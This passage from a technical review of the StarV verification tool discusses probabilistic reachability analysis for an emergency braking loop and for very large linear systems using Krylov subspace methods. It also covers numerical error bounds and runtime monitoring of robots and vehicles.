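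### Emergency braking

Tran and colleagues also name the emergency braking system as an application of ProbStarTL, but their evaluation reports no probability or running time for it. The published results for this system date from 2019 and use plain star sets. A probabilistic run would be informative because the loop contains two networks, the controller and one that converts braking force into acceleration. The StarV paper lists models with several interacting networks as work in progress, so it is unclear how far StarV currently supports such a loop.

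### Linear systems with thousands of variables

The other tests over time have large plants and no neural network. In a master's thesis supervised by Tran, Liu (2024) uses ProbStars to compute the probability that a linear system violates a safety condition within a bounded time. StarV includes a method of this kind, and Tran and colleagues report that they verified nine linear systems with up to 10,000 dimensions. They do not name the systems or give their probabilities. The nine systems are probably standard benchmarks that Bak (2018) analysed with plain sets in *Numerical Verification of 10000-dimensional Linear Systems 10000x Faster*, since there are also nine of those, with 10 to 10,922 dimensions.

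Without a controller, the state at time t is e^(At) x(0), where A is the plant's matrix. There are no ReLU splits, so each time step needs only one star and the predicate never changes. The difficulty is the size of e^(At), which for a system with a million variables has 10¹² entries and takes up about 8 terabytes, as Bak, Tran and Johnson (2019) point out in *Numerical Verification of Affine Systems with up to a Billion Dimensions*.

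Their method, which StarV adopts, avoids computing the whole matrix e^(At). Suppose the initial state is x(0) = Ez, where z contains only the i quantities that can vary, and the requirement depends only on o outputs, y = Cx. The analysis then needs only the small o × i matrix C e^(At) E, which the program can compute with one simulation per column of E. If o is smaller than i, it can instead simulate the transposed system once per output.

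Each simulation uses a Krylov subspace. Starting from a vector v, the program forms Av, A²v and so on up to Aᵏ⁻¹v, and looks for the solution among combinations of these k vectors. It calculates

e^(At) v ≈ ‖v‖ V_k e^(H_k t) e₁,

where the columns of V_k are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace, H_k is a k × k matrix that represents A within it, and e₁ is the first unit vector. The exponential of H_k is much easier to compute if k is small. The subspace depends on v, so this doesn't replace the plant with one simplified model for all starting states.

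For an electrical circuit with 10,923 variables, ten initial quantities and two outputs, Bak and colleagues needed a subspace of dimension k = 63. They checked 20,000 time steps in 3.8 seconds, while an earlier method took a little over 24 hours. The gain depends on the system. The space station module model needed k = 273, the same as its number of variables, so the subspace did not reduce the size of the problem.

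### Numerical error in the simulations

The Krylov formula is an approximation whose error depends on k. In 2018, Bak increased k until the results for k and k + 1 agreed closely, which tests convergence but doesn't bound the error. Bak and colleagues later used a proven error bound, which the program evaluates after each round, and stopped when it fell below 10⁻⁶. They still describe the approach as numerical because the program doesn't track rounding errors. Bak acknowledges a small chance that an inaccurate matrix exponential hides a violation. For the unsafe versions of the nine benchmarks, the counterexamples differed from separate high-accuracy simulations by a relative error of at most 6.6 × 10⁻⁹.

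A simulation error affects the violation probability in the same way as a small shift of the unsafe boundary. Suppose the boundary lies six standard deviations from the mean of a Gaussian output, which gives a violation probability of about 10⁻⁹. A shift of a millionth of a standard deviation changes this probability by about six parts in a million, which is negligible beside the other errors. But if the output varies so little that the error is a tenth of its standard deviation, the probability can rise by 84%. A tool could account for the error by shifting the boundary by the largest possible error, away from the mean for the lower bound on the probability and towards it for the upper bound. Truncation makes this possible because the simulation error grows with the size of the initial state, which truncation limits.

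The difficulty of computing the probability depends on the number of random quantities, not the number of state variables. The largest system that Bak and colleagues analysed, a model of heat spreading through a block, has a billion variables and took about 30 hours to analyse. Only one initial quantity varies, so if it had a Gaussian distribution, the probability would be a one-dimensional integral. In the space station model, all 273 variables are uncertain at the start, and Botev considers tilting generally reliable only up to about 100 variables.

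Long horizons also create many constraints. For the circuit, "unsafe at some step" is a union of 20,000 overlapping events, so inclusion-exclusion is infeasible. If the safe region is convex, the complement, "safe at every step", is a single polytope in ten variables with at least 20,000 linear constraints. Linear programs can remove the redundant constraints, and the integral remains ten-dimensional.

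These large linear systems test how StarV handles the plant, without the splits that make neural control loops computationally demanding. In principle, one could combine a neural controller with a large linear plant. The network receives only a few measurements, so the analysis needs to track how those measurements respond to the initial state and to each earlier control command. The Krylov method can compute both responses without storing the full state. The number of stars would grow with the splits, as it does for a small plant. Neither Liu nor Tran and colleagues describe such a test.

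### Verification while the system runs

StarV's developers have also used reachability analysis on robots in operation. The StarV paper cites two projects, presented at MEMOCODE 2024 and ICCPS 2025. The first monitors people and robots on construction sites, and the second addresses vehicles. In both, software uses laser-scanner and camera data to derive a linear model of how the person or vehicle moves, then predicts where they could go. Tran and colleagues state that this work is not yet fully integrated into StarV. Speed matters more here than in a design check because a warning has to arrive before the event. With 0.1-second steps, the cruise-control analysis took 1.8 seconds to cover one second of driving (10 steps) and 29 seconds to cover five (50 steps). A linear motion model without a neural network needs only one star per step, so it should be much faster.
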